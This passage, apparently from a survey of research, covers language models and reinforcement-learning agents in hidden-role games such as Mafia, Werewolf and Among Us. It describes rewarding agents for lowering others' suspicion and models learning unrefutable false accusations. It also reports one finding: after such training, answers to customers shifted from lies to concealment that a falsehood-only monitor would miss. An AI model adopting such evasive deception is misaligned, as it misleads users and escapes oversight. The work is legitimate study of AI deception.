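The votes sometimes misled the crewmates. In one episode, the impostor tried to freeze the pink crewmate and missed. The others apparently could not tell which of the two had fired and voted out pink. The impostor then tried to freeze green and missed again. Green immediately voted for the impostor and kept that vote at almost every step until purple switched its vote to the impostor, giving them a majority. This reading comes from watching the episode afterwards. Kopparapu and colleagues did not alter individual votes to test whether the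 other players would respond.

### Rewarding an agent for hiding its role

Experimenters can also reward deception directly. Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022) did this in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, using a game called Rescue the General. Four blue soldiers know where a general is and must drag him to the edge of the map, which takes at least two of them. One red soldier must find the general and shoot him, and one green soldier harvests trees. Only red can see which team the others belong to. Nobody can talk, so players must judge one another by how they move and shoot.

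The red agent receives its usual reward for winning and a bonus for actions that would make others less confident that it is red. For each action *a* and each observing player, the software calculates the bonus in four steps:

1. The agent predicts how its situation looks to the observer, who may not know what the agent has seen.
2. It predicts how likely a red, a green and a blue player would each be to take action *a* in that apparent situation. Call these probabilities π(*a* | red), π(*a* | green) and π(*a* | blue).
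3. It predicts the probabilities *P*(red), *P*(green) and *P*(blue) that the observer currently assigns to its possible roles.
4. It uses Bayes' rule to estimate the factor by which the action would multiply the observer's belief in its true role:

ρ = π(*a* | red) / [π(*a* | red)·*P*(red) + π(*a* | green)·*P*(green) + π(*a* | blue)·*P*(blue)].

The bonus is −log ρ. It is positive if the action lowers the observer's suspicion and negative if the action raises it.

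Suppose a blue observer thinks the agent is red with probability 0.2, green with probability 0.2 and blue with probability 0.6. A red player would shoot east with probability 0.5, and any other player with probability 0.1. If the agent shoots east, ρ is 0.5/0.18, or about 2.8, so the observer's suspicion rises from 0.2 to 0.56 and the bonus is about −1.0. Suppose instead that a green player would walk to a nearby tree with probability 0.6, and a red or blue player with probability 0.1. If the agent walks to the tree, ρ is 0.5, so the suspicion falls from 0.2 to 0.1 and the bonus is about +0.7.

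The bonus depends on what the observer can work out. Red loses nothing by shooting the general if it expects the observer not to recognise the target. It also gains little by trying to fool someone already certain of its role. The software adds up the bonuses from the other living players, leaving out most of those out of sight. Aitchison and colleagues scaled the total to provide roughly a quarter of red's reward.

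A separate part of the network makes these predictions, and it learns them from the other agents' own predictions. The researchers discard this part after training. The finished agent therefore misleads others without explicitly making these predictions, which illustrates how hard it is to identify an intention in a machine from its behaviour.

Aitchison and colleagues compared four training runs with the bonus and four without it. By the end, blue players assigned an average probability of 0.617 to each player's true role if red had received the bonus, and 0.707 if it had not. A blue player who ignored everything it saw and went by the team sizes would average 0.659. They conclude that the deceptive agents left blue worse informed than if it had seen nothing, but the lower figure's margin of error, 0.08, is too wide to confirm this. Red's average score rose only slightly with the bonus,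 from −8.71 to −7.21, where −10 is a loss and 10 a win, and the difference appeared only at the end of training.

The experiment shows that an agent can learn to manipulate beliefs if the reward measures them, but without the bonus, competition alone did not teach the red agents to hide their role. Aitchison and colleagues suggest that deception was either less valuable than they had expected or too difficult to learn. Green, however, became increasingly deceptive without the bonus. The researchers suspect that red had started posing as green, so green had to avoid looking green to survive blue's hostility.

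### Rewarding crewmates for informing one another

Agents built on language models start with a shared language, so training does not have to create one. It still has to link what an agent says to what happens later, and a single win at the end of a long game is weak evidence about which sentence helped.

In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained language models to play the crewmates in a two-dimensional version of Among Us with one impostor. They used no records of human games, whereas the Diplomacy agent Cicero was trained on many. Each player speaks twice in a discussion. Before the first message and between messages, the software prompts every crewmate to say whom it would vote for. These answers do not affect the game, but they measure how each message changes the crewmates' beliefs.

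The training uses this measure in two ways. To improve listening, it teaches each crewmate to predict the true impostor after every message. To improve speaking, it rewards a message according to how far it moves the other crewmates' beliefs towards the true impostor. A useful message earns no reward if the others draw the wrong conclusion from it, so the reward for speaking depends on how well the others listen. Aitchison and colleagues instead rewarded an agent for moving others' beliefs about roles away from the truth.

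Crewmates trained with both signals won twice as often as crewmates trained by standard reinforcement learning, and more than three times as often as untrained models over four times their size. These crewmates began to accuse suspects directly and offer evidence. In tests by Sarkar and colleagues, their strategy remained effective against both fixed impostors and impostors that adapted.

The speaking reward does not depend on whether a message is true. A crewmate who invented a sighting of the real impostor would earn as much as one who reported a true sighting. The method can therefore produce discussions that identify the impostor without being honest.

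### Training language models on wins and losses

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, tested whether a model can learn these games from their results alone. They trained a model in one seat of six games, with fixed language models in the other seats, and gave it a reward of 1 if its side won and 0 if it lost. In Werewolf, the average reward peaked at 0.88 but ended at 0.38. In Avalon, it rose from 0.23 to 0.39. Secret Hitler gave the best result, at about 0.63. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training on wins and losses alone does not reliably teach a model these games.

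Rewarding models for correctly identifying roles worked better. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, went from 55 to 78 percent accuracy in identifying players' sides in Avalon. In Werewolf, training raised its score for identifying the wolves, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.42 to 0.53 after one day of discussion and from 0.34 to 0.75 after three. The larger gain after three days suggests the model had learned to use evidence as it accumulated. Zhang and colleagues could also train models to steer votes, but those gains depended more on what they rewarded.

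He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, got much larger gains from training on wins and losses. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on three hidden-role games: Werewolf; Undercover, in which two of the six players have a slightly different secret word from everyone else; and Insider, in which one player secretly knows the word that the others are trying to guess. They kept three other games for testing: Resistance, which resembles Avalon, and Spyfall and Chameleon, in which one player must pretend to know a secret.

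In the supervised stage, Qwen3-4B learned to imitate three stronger models: GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o and Gemma-3-27B. It trained only on the winning players' turns from 292 games. In the reinforcement stage, the model played one seat, frozen copies of its supervised version played its teammates, and Gemma-3-27B played the other side. The game's rules determined the winner, so training did not need an LLM judge, a language model that labels or scores what other agents say.

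The software played each starting arrangement of roles and seats eight times. If the model received reward *r* in one of these games, all its turns in that game received the same score,

*A* = (*r* − the mean of the eight rewards) / (the standard deviation of the eight rewards).

If the model won two of the eight games, for example, each turn in a winning game scored about +1.73 and each turn in a losing game about −0.58. The algorithm then made turns with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely, while limiting how far the model could drift from its supervised version. A lie in a winning game gets the same credit as the vote that won it, so training can separate useful turns from incidental ones only over many games.

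The table gives Qwen3-4B's win rates at each stage. Each of the last four columns combines all six games. The training did not involve Qwen3.8-27B.

| Stage | Trained games, against Gemma | Held-out games, against Gemma | Majority, against Gemma | Majority, against Qwen3.8 | Hidden side, against Gemma | Hidden side, against Qwen3.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.3% | 38.6% | 26.1% | 30.8% | 45.8% | 26.7% |
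| Supervised | 56.7% | 39.7% | 44.4% | 40.8% | 51.9% | 37.5% |
| 180 updates | 81.1% | 54.4% | 61.1% | 57.2% | 74.4% | 37.5% |
| 240 updates | 85.6% | 44.7% | 66.4% | 54.2% | 63.9% | 35.6% |

Imitation improved play only on the games used in training, whereas reinforcement learning also improved play on the held-out games. The best prompting method the researchers tried, a strategy guide written by GPT-5, raised the untrained model to only 41.7 percent on the training games and 42.8 percent on the held-out games.

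The 54.4 percent figure is somewhat inflated because He and colleagues chose that checkpoint for its performance on the held-out games. A second run of the same method was at 38.1 percent after 180 updates, slightly below the supervised model. Ten runs of a lighter version all ended above the supervised model, averaging 45.8 percent. The gains on the trained games were much more consistent, and models with 1.7 billion and 32 billion parameters also passed 80 percent.

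The researchers then entered the models in a tournament of 17 competitive games, most without hidden roles, and rated them by Elo. Elo ratings are computed from wins and losses so that the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-4B by 42 points over its supervised version, enough to win about 56 percent of games between the two. In hidden-role games, the gain was 71 points. None of the three model sizes changed significantly in games about bluffing, broader social-strategy games or simple matrix games like those that Lowe and colleagues used. The other two sizes also improved at bargaining. The models therefore learned skills that were fairly specific to hidden roles.

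He and colleagues also tried training the model in every seat of one team, which worked about as well on the trained games but reached only 47 percent on the held-out ones. When one model played both sides, training collapsed after about 90 updates. These results may differ from Zhang and colleagues' because He and colleagues began with a supervised stage, compared repeated plays of the same arrangement and used a strong opponent, but neither study isolates which of these mattered.

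### What the agents learned from winning

A higher win rate could come from better inference about roles, better concealment or better exploitation of a particular opponent. The majority seems to have improved at both inference and coordination. The share of its votes cast for a hidden player rose from 63 percent after the supervised stage to 82 percent after 180 updates in the trained games, and from 47 to 64 percent in the held-out games. The majority also won more often against Qwen3.8-27B, which it had not played against before, so its gains did not come only from exploiting Gemma's habits.

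Much of the gain in Werewolf came from coordinating around a player with genuine information. After reinforcement learning, seers revealed their results in 63 percent of their speeches, up from 35 percent. All the villagers voted for the same werewolf on the first day in 37 of 60 games, and they won 36 of those. Before the training, they did so in 15 games and won 9 of them.

The villagers partly achieved this by copying one another. In one game, the Seer said that two players were suspicious for trying to get Shirley voted out. The other three villagers repeated the accusation word for word, including Shirley, who referred to herself by name. They voted out one of the two, who was a werewolf. Copying is an efficient way to agree on a target, but if villagers repeat whatever an apparent Seer says, a werewolf could fool them simply by claiming to be the Seer first.

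Hidden players learned to copy the majority. After 120 updates, 45 percent of their speeches nearly duplicated something an opponent had said, up from 2 percent at the start of reinforcement learning. In one game of Chameleon, the player who did not know the secret word repeated a citizen's clue and then a citizen's accusation, and the group voted out an innocent player. Game theory predicts this imitation, but the model learned it from wins and losses alone. After 240 updates, the share of near-duplicate speeches had fallen to 3 percent.

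Hidden players also changed how they lied during training. He and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5.5 as an LLM judge to label public speeches. The judge saw each player's role and private information, but not the stage of training or the result. The share of hidden players' speeches that accused someone they knew to be innocent rose from 22 percent after the supervised stage to 34 percent after 180 updates and 40 percent after 240. Over the same stages, the share that misstated a fact they knew about the game fell from 13 percent to 8 and then 7 percent. Other players can often refute a false claim about a vote or a clue, but they cannot use the record of the game to refute a remark that someone seems suspicious.

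The researchers discarded any label whose supporting quotation did not appear in the speech, but the judge could still have misunderstood the words it quoted. They also read 40 labels and agreed with all 16 that concerned false accusations or white lies, which is reassuring, although the sample is small. "Known" in these labels means that the game had given the player the information, so the labels do not establish what the model represented internally when it spoke.

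This new style of deception worked mainly against Gemma, the opponent the model had trained with, apparently because the hidden side had learned what Gemma would believe. Reinforcement learning raised the hidden side's win rate against Gemma from 51.9 to 74.4 percent but left it unchanged at 37.5 percent against Qwen3.8-27B. The supervised stage had helped against both. One unfamiliar opponent is limited evidence, but Qwen's general strength cannot easily explain the difference, because the majority improved against it.

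Longer training made some of these habits worse. Between 180 and 240 updates, Qwen3-4B continued to improve on the trained games but lost nearly ten points on the held-out ones, mostly when it played a hidden role. Spies in Resistance, who win by sabotaging missions, sabotaged 60 percent of them, down from 98 percent. Chameleons who were caught could still win by guessing the secret word, but their success rate fell from 92 to 37 percent, and one of them guessed "moo", its own earlier clue.

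### Whether misleading habits carry over

Agents that communicate with invented symbols cannot use them to lie outside the game, where the symbols have no meaning, but a language model could lie in other settings too. He and colleagues tested this with AI-LieDar, a set of 290 conversations in which an assistant has an incentive to hide bad news, such as a fault in a product it is selling. GPT-6-Luna played the human and judged the answers.

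| Stage | Truthful | Concealing or equivocating | Falsifying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 15.5% | 22.4% | 62.1% |
| Supervised | 26.2% | 27.2% | 46.6% |
| 180 updates | 20.8% | 39.1% | 40.1% |
| 240 updates | 23.9% | 45.3% | 30.8% |

The supervised stage made the model more honest. After it, the model more often mentioned a faulty zipper instead of telling the customer that there were no known issues. Reinforcement learning then reduced outright falsehoods further, but the model replaced them with omissions and vague answers. The share of truthful answers did not change significantly.

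The test therefore gives no sign that learning to deceive in games made the model deceive more often elsewhere, but it does suggest that a preference for misleading statements that are hard to refute can carry over. The cause is less certain, because He and colleagues did not compare the model with one given similar training on a task without deception, and reinforcement learning might make a model's answers more evasive for some other reason. The trained model also failed to reply on about 4 percent of its turns, which the supervised model almost never did. Still, a monitor that checked only for false statements would have recorded steady improvement throughout the reinforcement stage, even though customers were no more likely to hear the truth.

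## Experiments on when and how players may speak

Hidden players find it harder to copy the majority if everyone must commit to a message before hearing anyone else's. The discussion format could therefore change who wins even if the players and their roles stay the same. Huang and Xiao tested this in 7,416 games of Mafia among 8 to 100 copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from Anthropic.

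### Comparing each vote with chance

Depending on the format, the players talk simultaneously, in turn or not at all. When they take turns, each player speaks once, going around a circle, and the software picks the starting player and direction at random every day. Players always vote simultaneously.

Huang and Xiao tested all three formats with nine combinations of group size and number of mafia, from 8 players with 2 mafia to 46 players with 5. Each group played up to 60 games, and its members rewrote their strategy notes after each game. In nearly every comparison, groups using different formats received the same role assignments, so no format benefited from easier assignments.

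Win rates are hard to compare across these combinations, because 5 mafia among 16 players are much stronger than 1. The researchers therefore compared each vote with a random one, which would remove a mafioso with probability *m*/*n* if *m* of the *n* living players are mafia. They defined the tilt, θ, by

logit *q* = logit(*m*/*n*) + θ,

where *q* is the actual probability that the vote removes a mafioso. The tilt is thus a shift in log-odds relative to chance, and it is positive if the citizens find mafia more often than random voting would. With 3 mafia among 16 players, a random vote succeeds 19 percent of the time. A tilt of +1 multiplies the odds by about 2.72, which raises the chance to 39 percent, and a tilt of −1 lowers it to 8 percent. To estimate θ for a set of games, Huang and Xiao found the value at which the expected number of mafia voted out equals the actual number.

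A given tilt has a larger effect in a large group because it applies to more votes. Raising the tilt from 0 to 0.1 adds about 5 percentage points to the citizens' win rate with 16 players and 3 mafia, and about 8 points with 100 players and 7 mafia.

Silent citizens did clearly worse than chance in six of the nine combinations. With 5 mafia among 16 players, their tilt was −0.84 and they won 3 percent of games. Huang and Xiao suspect that the mafia coordinated through the public voting record and chose their night victims well. Because the zero-information game would set the baseline too high, they measure the value of talk as the difference between a talking group and a silent one.

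### What talk adds to silence

Simultaneous talk helped the citizens in all nine combinations, raising the tilt by 0.35 to 1.05 over silence. With 46 players and 5 mafia, the gain was 0.62, which multiplies the odds of choosing a mafioso at each vote by nearly 1.9. Over a game of up to 23 votes, this raised the citizens' win rate from 29 to 70 percent.

Turn-taking removed most of the gain of simultaneous talk over silence, although players made just as many statements. Turn-taking was clearly worse than simultaneous talk in seven of the nine combinations and clearly better than silence in only three. With 2 mafia among 16 players, it did slightly worse than silence, but that result was no longer clear once the researchers excluded games in which a software fault had erased part of a player's memory. The advantage of simultaneous talk over silence remained in all nine combinations after the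 same exclusion.

The effect can be expressed as the number of mafia that would make a 16-player game fair. In the zero-information game, this number is 2.59. Huang and Xiao estimated it at 3.73 with simultaneous talk, 2.35 with silence and 2.23 with turn-taking. Simultaneous talk let the citizens face about one more mafioso in a fair game, while turn-taking did not help them.

Writing a statement also gives a language model a chance to reason before it votes, so the gain might have come from the writing itself. Huang and Xiao tested this by giving silent players a private planning turn, which did not help in either group. *SocialGym* (2026), a collection of games for evaluating language models, describes a similar check with other models. In its game of werewolves and villagers, the werewolves won 73 percent of games without discussion and 69 percent when silent players could reason privately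 before voting. The villagers played by GPT-5-mini won 22 percent of games with private reasoning and 96 percent with discussion, so most of the benefit came from what players heard.

Discussion helps players partly by letting them coordinate. Another *SocialGym* game ends with three finalists who must all propose the same division of a prize. They did so in 40 percent of finals with discussion and 2 percent without it.

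### Turn-taking and imitation

Players agreed equally often whether they spoke simultaneously or in turns, but their agreement was usually a good guide to who was mafia only when they spoke simultaneously. The table compares days on which one player received at least three-quarters of the votes with all other days.

| | Simultaneous talk | Turn-taking |
|---|---|---|
| Days with such a one-sided vote | 13.3% | 13.8% |
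| Mafia voted out on those days, relative to chance | 2.53 times | 1.08 times |
| Mafia voted out on other days, relative to chance | 1.06 times | 0.82 times |

If ten players all suspect Dora without having heard one another, they have probably noticed something about her, but if they speak in turn, nine of them may be repeating the first. Economists call this an information cascade, in which people follow those who acted before them and the later choices add little evidence. Inaccurate one-sided votes account for about two-fifths of the gap in accuracy between the two formats, and the rest comes from the remaining days.

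Players' statements about their own roles show the copying directly. Under turn-taking, citizens claimed to be citizens in 0.5 percent of statements when nobody had made that claim earlier in the day, and in 41 percent when somebody had. For mafia, the figure rose from 0.03 to 24 percent. On the first day, mafia who were not the opening speaker made this false claim 221 times, 220 of them after another player had made it. Turn-taking thus gave the mafia the opportunity to copy earlier claims, which the copying argument in game theory requires.

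Imitation also made the first speaker more likely to be voted out. Under turn-taking, 49 percent of later statements named the day's first speaker, and the group voted that player out 1.66 times as often as it would have if position made no difference. In simultaneous talk, no one truly speaks first, but the software still lists the statements in some order. Only 18 percent of the other statements named the player at the top of the list, and that player faced no extra risk. First speakers are usually citizens, because most players are, so this habit wasted votes. The effect was also stronger for citizens. The group voted out first speakers 1.72 times as often as expected when they were citizens and 1.25 times as often when they were mafia.

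Speaking first has the opposite effect in a cooperative discussion. In *When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026), three language models debated multiple-choice questions over four rounds and then decided by majority. Two were copies of a weaker model and the third was stronger. When the two sides started with different answers and the group settled on one of them, it chose the stronger model's answer 80 percent of the time if that model spoke first and 59 percent if it spoke last. Moving the stronger model from first to last lowered the group's accuracy only from 68.8 to 66.4 percent. In both settings, later speakers react to earlier ones. In a debate they may adopt an answer already given, but early in a day of Mafia they have little to react to except the player who spoke, whom they may suspect.

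The last speaker can have an advantage too, because nobody can reply before the vote. Costa and Vicente (2025) measured this in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, using ten models and 14,000 games of a much smaller version of Mafia. One mafioso, one detective who knows who the mafioso is, and one villager who knows nothing talk for two rounds in random order and then vote. The mafioso won 41 percent of games when speaking last, compared with 35 percent overall. Detectives won 72 percent when speaking last, compared with 65 percent overall, but villagers gained nothing. Speaking last helped the two players who were trying to persuade someone. Because their gains were similar, a random order mainly adds luck to the result, but a fixed order could favour one side.

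### Larger groups

Talk was less valuable in the largest groups, at least when players could read only some of it. With 70 players, a full day's statements would not fit in the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), so each player read a private random sample of 8 or 12 statements a day.

With 6 mafia among 70 players, those who read eight statements did clearly worse than silent players. Their tilt was 0.47 lower, and the citizens won 10 of 40 games, compared with 16 under silence. With twelve statements, the tilt was 0.30 lower than under silence, which could have been chance, and the citizens won 18 games. With 46 players, the tilt was slightly higher than under silence, by 0.23 with eight statements and 0.39 with twelve, though neither gain was clear by itself. From 46 players to 70, the tilt relative to silence fell by about 0.7 at both limits, and both drops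 were clear.

These games cannot show whether unrestricted talk would have helped 70 players. At 46 players, unrestricted talk raised the tilt by 0.80 over silence in the same set of role assignments, much more than either sample did. Eight statements are also a smaller share of what 70 players say than of what 46 say. Each format at 70 players had only one group learning from its own games, and groups that started the same way often developed differently.

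The talking groups did worst in the first ten days, when there was little to read, so longer transcripts do not explain the loss. However, Huang and Xiao estimate that a player who survived a 100-player game and read everything would need about 330,000 tokens (word fragments), more than the 200,000 this model can hold.

### An honest convention and its collapse

Simultaneous talk had its largest advantage over silence in the first games, before the players had any notes, when it raised the tilt by 1.25. Much of that gain came about because the model, without being instructed to, claimed to be a citizen in 91 percent of its opening statements as a citizen but only 30 percent as mafia. The first vote removed a mafioso in 13 of 23 games, compared with about four expected by chance.

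Bayes' rule shows how informative this habit was. Suppose that 3 of 16 players are mafia, so that each player is mafia with probability 3/16, or 19 percent. A mafioso says nothing about their role 70 percent of the time, and a citizen 9 percent. The probability that a player who makes no claim is mafia is therefore

(3 × 0.70) / (3 × 0.70 + 13 × 0.09) = 0.64.

The habit did not last. Citizens made the claim in only 21 percent of opening statements by the second and third games, and the rate later settled at 13 percent. The mafia almost stopped making it, at 0.6 percent or less. The same calculation then gives

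(3 × 0.994) / (3 × 0.994 + 13 × 0.87) = 0.21.

| | First games | Later games |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens who claim to be citizens | 91% | 13% |
| Mafia who claim to be citizens | 30% | at most 0.6% |
| Chance that a player who makes no claim is mafia | 64% | 21% |
| Chance that a player who makes the claim is mafia | 7% | about 1% |

The last two rows are only an illustration, because they use rates pooled over groups of different sizes and ignore everything else a player might notice. In a separate set of games with exactly 3 mafia among 16 players, all without notes, 95 percent of citizens and 19 percent of mafia made the claim. At those rates, a player who made no claim would have a 79 percent chance of being mafia. The votes do match the general pattern, however. The first day's vote fell on mafia at three times the chance rate in the first games, then at 1.7 times, and eventually at 1.2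 times.

Citizens mostly stopped claiming to be citizens, whereas the copying argument predicts that the mafia would start making the claim. The rare claims remained almost perfect evidence that a player was a citizen. Of the 935 players who claimed citizenship in later games, only four were mafia. Silence became uninformative because nearly everyone was now silent about their role.

The mafia had little visible reason to copy the citizens' claim. Across all the games with simultaneous talk, they claimed to be citizens in only 60 of 27,972 statements, and the group voted out those who did so 1.79 times as often as expected. The argument that the mafia would copy the claim depends on voters sparing players who make it, and these voters apparently did not. Citizens had a reason to stop making the claim, since the mafia killed those who made it 1.37 times as often as expected the following night.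 These are only correlations, and players who announce their role may differ from others in other ways.

Announcing a special role was far more dangerous. In a version with 26 players, 4 mafia and a detective, the mafia killed the detective on the night after the announcement in 40 of 46 cases. No mafioso pretended to be the detective in 120 games. The detective hardly helped the citizens, who won 65 percent of these games and 61 percent of matching games without a detective. Detectives are much more valuable in Braverman and colleagues' theory, where they follow a careful plan for when to reveal what they know.

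### Inherited notes that made play worse

To test whether the notes had caused the change, Huang and Xiao gave the same 40 role assignments, with 3 mafia among 16 players, to groups with no notes and to groups carrying notes from the sixtieth game of earlier groups. All groups now used simultaneous talk, and none could revise their notes.

Without notes, the citizens won 31 of 40 games, with a tilt of +1.36. The researchers tested six sets of notes, three from groups that had talked simultaneously and three from silent groups. With all six, citizens made the claim less often, between 2 and 24 percent of the time, and five sets clearly lowered the tilt. The tilt fell by an average of 1.37 with notes from talking groups and 1.25 with notes from silent ones. Advice accumulated over sixty games had therefore returned the citizens almost exactly to chance.

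The lost claim was only part of the damage, because the groups with notes also did worse from the second day onwards. The content of the notes may partly explain this. Nearly nine in ten notes recommended tracking how people voted. In groups that talked simultaneously, the share warning that analysts get killed rose from 28 to 73 percent over the games. The warning was accurate, since the mafia tended to kill citizens who had just voted against one of them. But a citizen who heeds it may withhold useful suspicions from the group.

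Explicit advice cannot be the whole explanation. Citizens whose notes said nothing about claims still made them only 19 percent of the time in their second game, and half of the groups that eventually wrote the idea down took 19 games or more to do so. Huang and Xiao could not rule out that having a page of strategy notes in the prompt makes a model more guarded, whatever the notes say. When the notes did recommend claiming, 79 percent of citizens made the claim.

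One of the six sets did not follow the pattern on the first day. Its players had stopped claiming citizenship but had developed a substitute signal, talking about a "framework" for the discussion, and their first votes hit mafia at 3.7 times chance. Groups can therefore replace a lost convention, though this happened only once. The groups that kept learning generally did no better. Their notes roughly doubled in length when they could talk, but their results did not improve consistently over sixty games.

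All of these results come from one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and one prompt design. The honest habit was observed only in this setup, and another model might begin by lying, or might learn to copy instead of falling silent. In the one test with a different model, the stronger Claude Sonnet 5 played the mafia against Haiku citizens for 30 games and lowered the citizens' win rate by 22 percentage points. The comparison between formats in the first games is safer to generalise than the later history because it did not involve notes, but it still needs repeating with other models.

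### Letting agents decide when to speak

People in a group chat choose when to post, rather than taking turns or all posting at once. In a hidden-role game, their timing can itself look suspicious. Designers of artificial players have tried several ways of letting those players choose when to speak.

The simplest way to decide who speaks is an auction. In *Werewolf Arena* (Bailis, Friedhoff and Chen, 2024), every player in a game of Werewolf bids before each turn. A bid of 0 means the player would rather listen, 1 that it has general thoughts, 2 that it has something specific and important to say, 3 that it urgently needs to speak, and 4 that someone has addressed it directly. The highest bidder speaks. If players tie, the software chooses among them at random but favours anyone the last speaker mentioned. The discussion ends after eight turns, which is the number of players at the start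 of the game. Fauchard and colleagues (2026) used the same bidding and the same limit.

Most players began the day by bidding 0. Players whom the last speaker had mentioned bid 4 about 40 percent of the time, so accusing someone tended to let that person speak next. In one game, the seer revealed that a player named Ginger was a werewolf. Ginger and her partner both bid 4, while the villagers bid 0 or 2 and let the werewolves answer. Under Huang and Xiao's turn-taking, by contrast, an accused player who has already spoken that day cannot reply.

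Bailis and colleagues also asked every player for a provisional vote after each line of discussion. A majority usually formed between the second and fifth lines, so players who won the early turns had a good chance of settling the outcome. The researchers see this as a sign that bidding brings useful information out early, but they did not compare bidding with a fixed order. Early agreement is also not necessarily accurate, as Huang and Xiao's one-sided votes show. The tournament used only ten games for each pair of models. In the final match, GPT-4's werewolves spoke 3.1 times a round and Gemini 1.5 Pro's spoke 1.8 times. Bailis and colleagues think the extra talk helped Gemini's villagers identify GPT-4's werewolves.

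Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky (2025), in *Time to Talk*, removed turns and placed one agent in each of 21 text-chat games of Mafia with people. Each in-game day lasted two minutes. The agent used the language model Llama 3.1 in two steps. A scheduler read the chat and chose whether to send a message or wait. If it chose to send, a generator wrote the message. When the agent had written less than an equal share of the messages (one in seven with seven players left, for example), its prompt included an instruction to say more, and otherwise an instruction to hold back. After generating a message, the agent waited one second per word to imitate typing.

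The agent sent an average of 4.3 messages a day and the human players 4.5, with similar gaps between messages. The prompt guarantees some of this similarity by steering the agent towards an average share of the messages. The agent won about as often as people did on each side, although 21 games are only enough to detect a large difference. Afterwards, the human players rated its timing 3.2 out of 5.

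The player who had talked most that day was much more likely to leave the game. Eckhaus and colleagues treat this as support for an agent that avoids extremes in how much it talks. But players may also talk more because they are already under suspicion and have more to answer. Only an experiment that made some players talk more than others could separate these explanations.

In both systems, the agent decides to speak before it knows what it would say. *Beyond What to Say* (Tanaka, Uchiyama and colleagues, 2026) reversed this order for Werewolf. Whenever someone posts a message, or nobody has posted for ten seconds, the agent drafts four private thoughts. It scores the three more deliberate ones from 1 to 5 on criteria such as whether the thought would help its team, reveal a secret or contradict an earlier statement. When nobody in particular is due to speak, the agent voices the highest-scoring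 thought if it scores at least 4.0. It needs a score of at least 4.3 to interrupt someone else, and it always answers when the group expects a reply from it.

Ten people watched replays of 60 games and compared these agents with simpler ones that decided mostly by whose turn it seemed to be. They rated the new agents' timing at 3.9 out of 7 and the simpler agents' at 3.3, but with so few raters, none of the differences in the study were statistically significant. Four people found the simpler agents' games more natural, three preferred the new agents' games, and three had no preference. The study did not compare win rates, so it does not show whether well-timed silence helps a werewolf survive.

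Many researchers avoid the question of when players should speak by imposing turns. Ahn and colleagues did so in their Among Us meetings to keep messages from colliding and make each one easy to attribute. Fixed turns make transcripts easier to analyse, but if Huang and Xiao's results hold for other models, they also encourage imitation and expose whoever speaks first.

### Deadlines and message limits

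Discussion phases also differ in how they end. Ahn and colleagues limit both the number of turns and the length of meetings, which last 120 seconds, including 35 seconds for voting at the end. AIWolfDial, an annual competition for Werewolf agents, added a track in which players may speak up to four times, at any point during a ten-minute day. Under such a limit, every remark uses up a chance to respond later. Tanaka and colleagues' agent saves its last message of the day to announce its vote.

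Language models seem to handle a limit on turns much better than a limit on time, though the best evidence comes from a game without hidden roles. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had pairs of models negotiate a job contract within four to six minutes, with longer messages using up more time. Two copies of GPT-5.1 reached a deal in 4 percent of negotiations when told the time limit only at the start, and in 32 percent when shown the time left at every turn. With a limit of five to nine turns instead, they reached a deal at least 98 percent of the time.

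The copies of GPT-5.1 could clearly negotiate, but they did not adjust to the time limit. A repeated reminder to act with urgency helped them even more than a countdown did, so they lacked more than exact information about the time. The benefit of a countdown varied between models and was statistically clear in only five of ten comparisons.

Mafia players have to make an accusation early enough for others to act on it, and answer one before the vote. An agent that plays well when players take turns may therefore play badly under a time limit. Models that write long private reasoning are especially at risk. In Sehgal and colleagues' negotiations, Qwen3-8B made deals 31 percent of the time without such reasoning and never with it, because the reasoning left time for very few messages. Tanaka and colleagues' agent, which calls a language model five times before it speaks, had a similar problem.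 Raters most often complained that players failed to answer direct questions, even when an answer could have cleared them.

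## Matches between language models: who misleads and who detects

Huang and Xiao used the same model for every player and changed how the players could talk. Researchers who want to know which language models lie well, and which are hard to fool, usually keep the rules fixed and change the models instead. A game directly records only who won, who survived and how each player voted, so these researchers have to infer both skills from the same few numbers.

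### When every player is a copy

Curvo compared three models in a game with three traitors and seven faithful players. The game follows the rules of Mafia, with players speaking in turn, and the traitors win once they equal the faithful in number. Each model played ten games, filling all ten seats in each.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traitors who survived to the end | 33% | 33% | 93% |
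| Faithful players' votes that named a traitor | 56% | 55% | 10% |
| Agreement among the faithful when voting | 83% | 73% | 58% |
| "Deception effectiveness" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Curvo concluded that GPT-4o is better at deceiving than the other two models but worse at detecting deception, and suggested that deception may improve faster than detection as models become more capable.

These results cannot separate skill at lying from skill at detecting lies. Either good lying by GPT-4o traitors or poor lie detection by GPT-4o faithful players could explain both the traitors' survival and the faithful players' poor voting.

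GPT-4o's faithful players did worse than guessing. At the first vote, three traitors and six faithful players remain, so a faithful player choosing at random among the other eight would name a traitor 37.5 percent of the time. GPT-4o's faithful players did so 10 percent of the time over the whole game, so something must have steered their votes away from the traitors. The traitors' arguments may have persuaded them, but they would also have voted badly if they simply joined the first accusation they heard and the traitors tended to make it.

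The ten games provide limited evidence because each can end after a few votes. If the faithful catch nobody, the traitors win after two votes, because two murders and two mistaken votes leave three traitors and three faithful. GPT-4o's average survival rate and its spread across games are consistent with eight games of this kind and two in which the faithful caught one traitor. If the games went this way, the result rests on 22 group decisions.

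The "deception effectiveness" score was meant to measure how often traitors get faithful players removed. All three models scored perfectly, although two of them lost two-thirds of their traitors, so the score does not distinguish successful deceivers from unsuccessful ones.

### Giving the liar and the listener to different models

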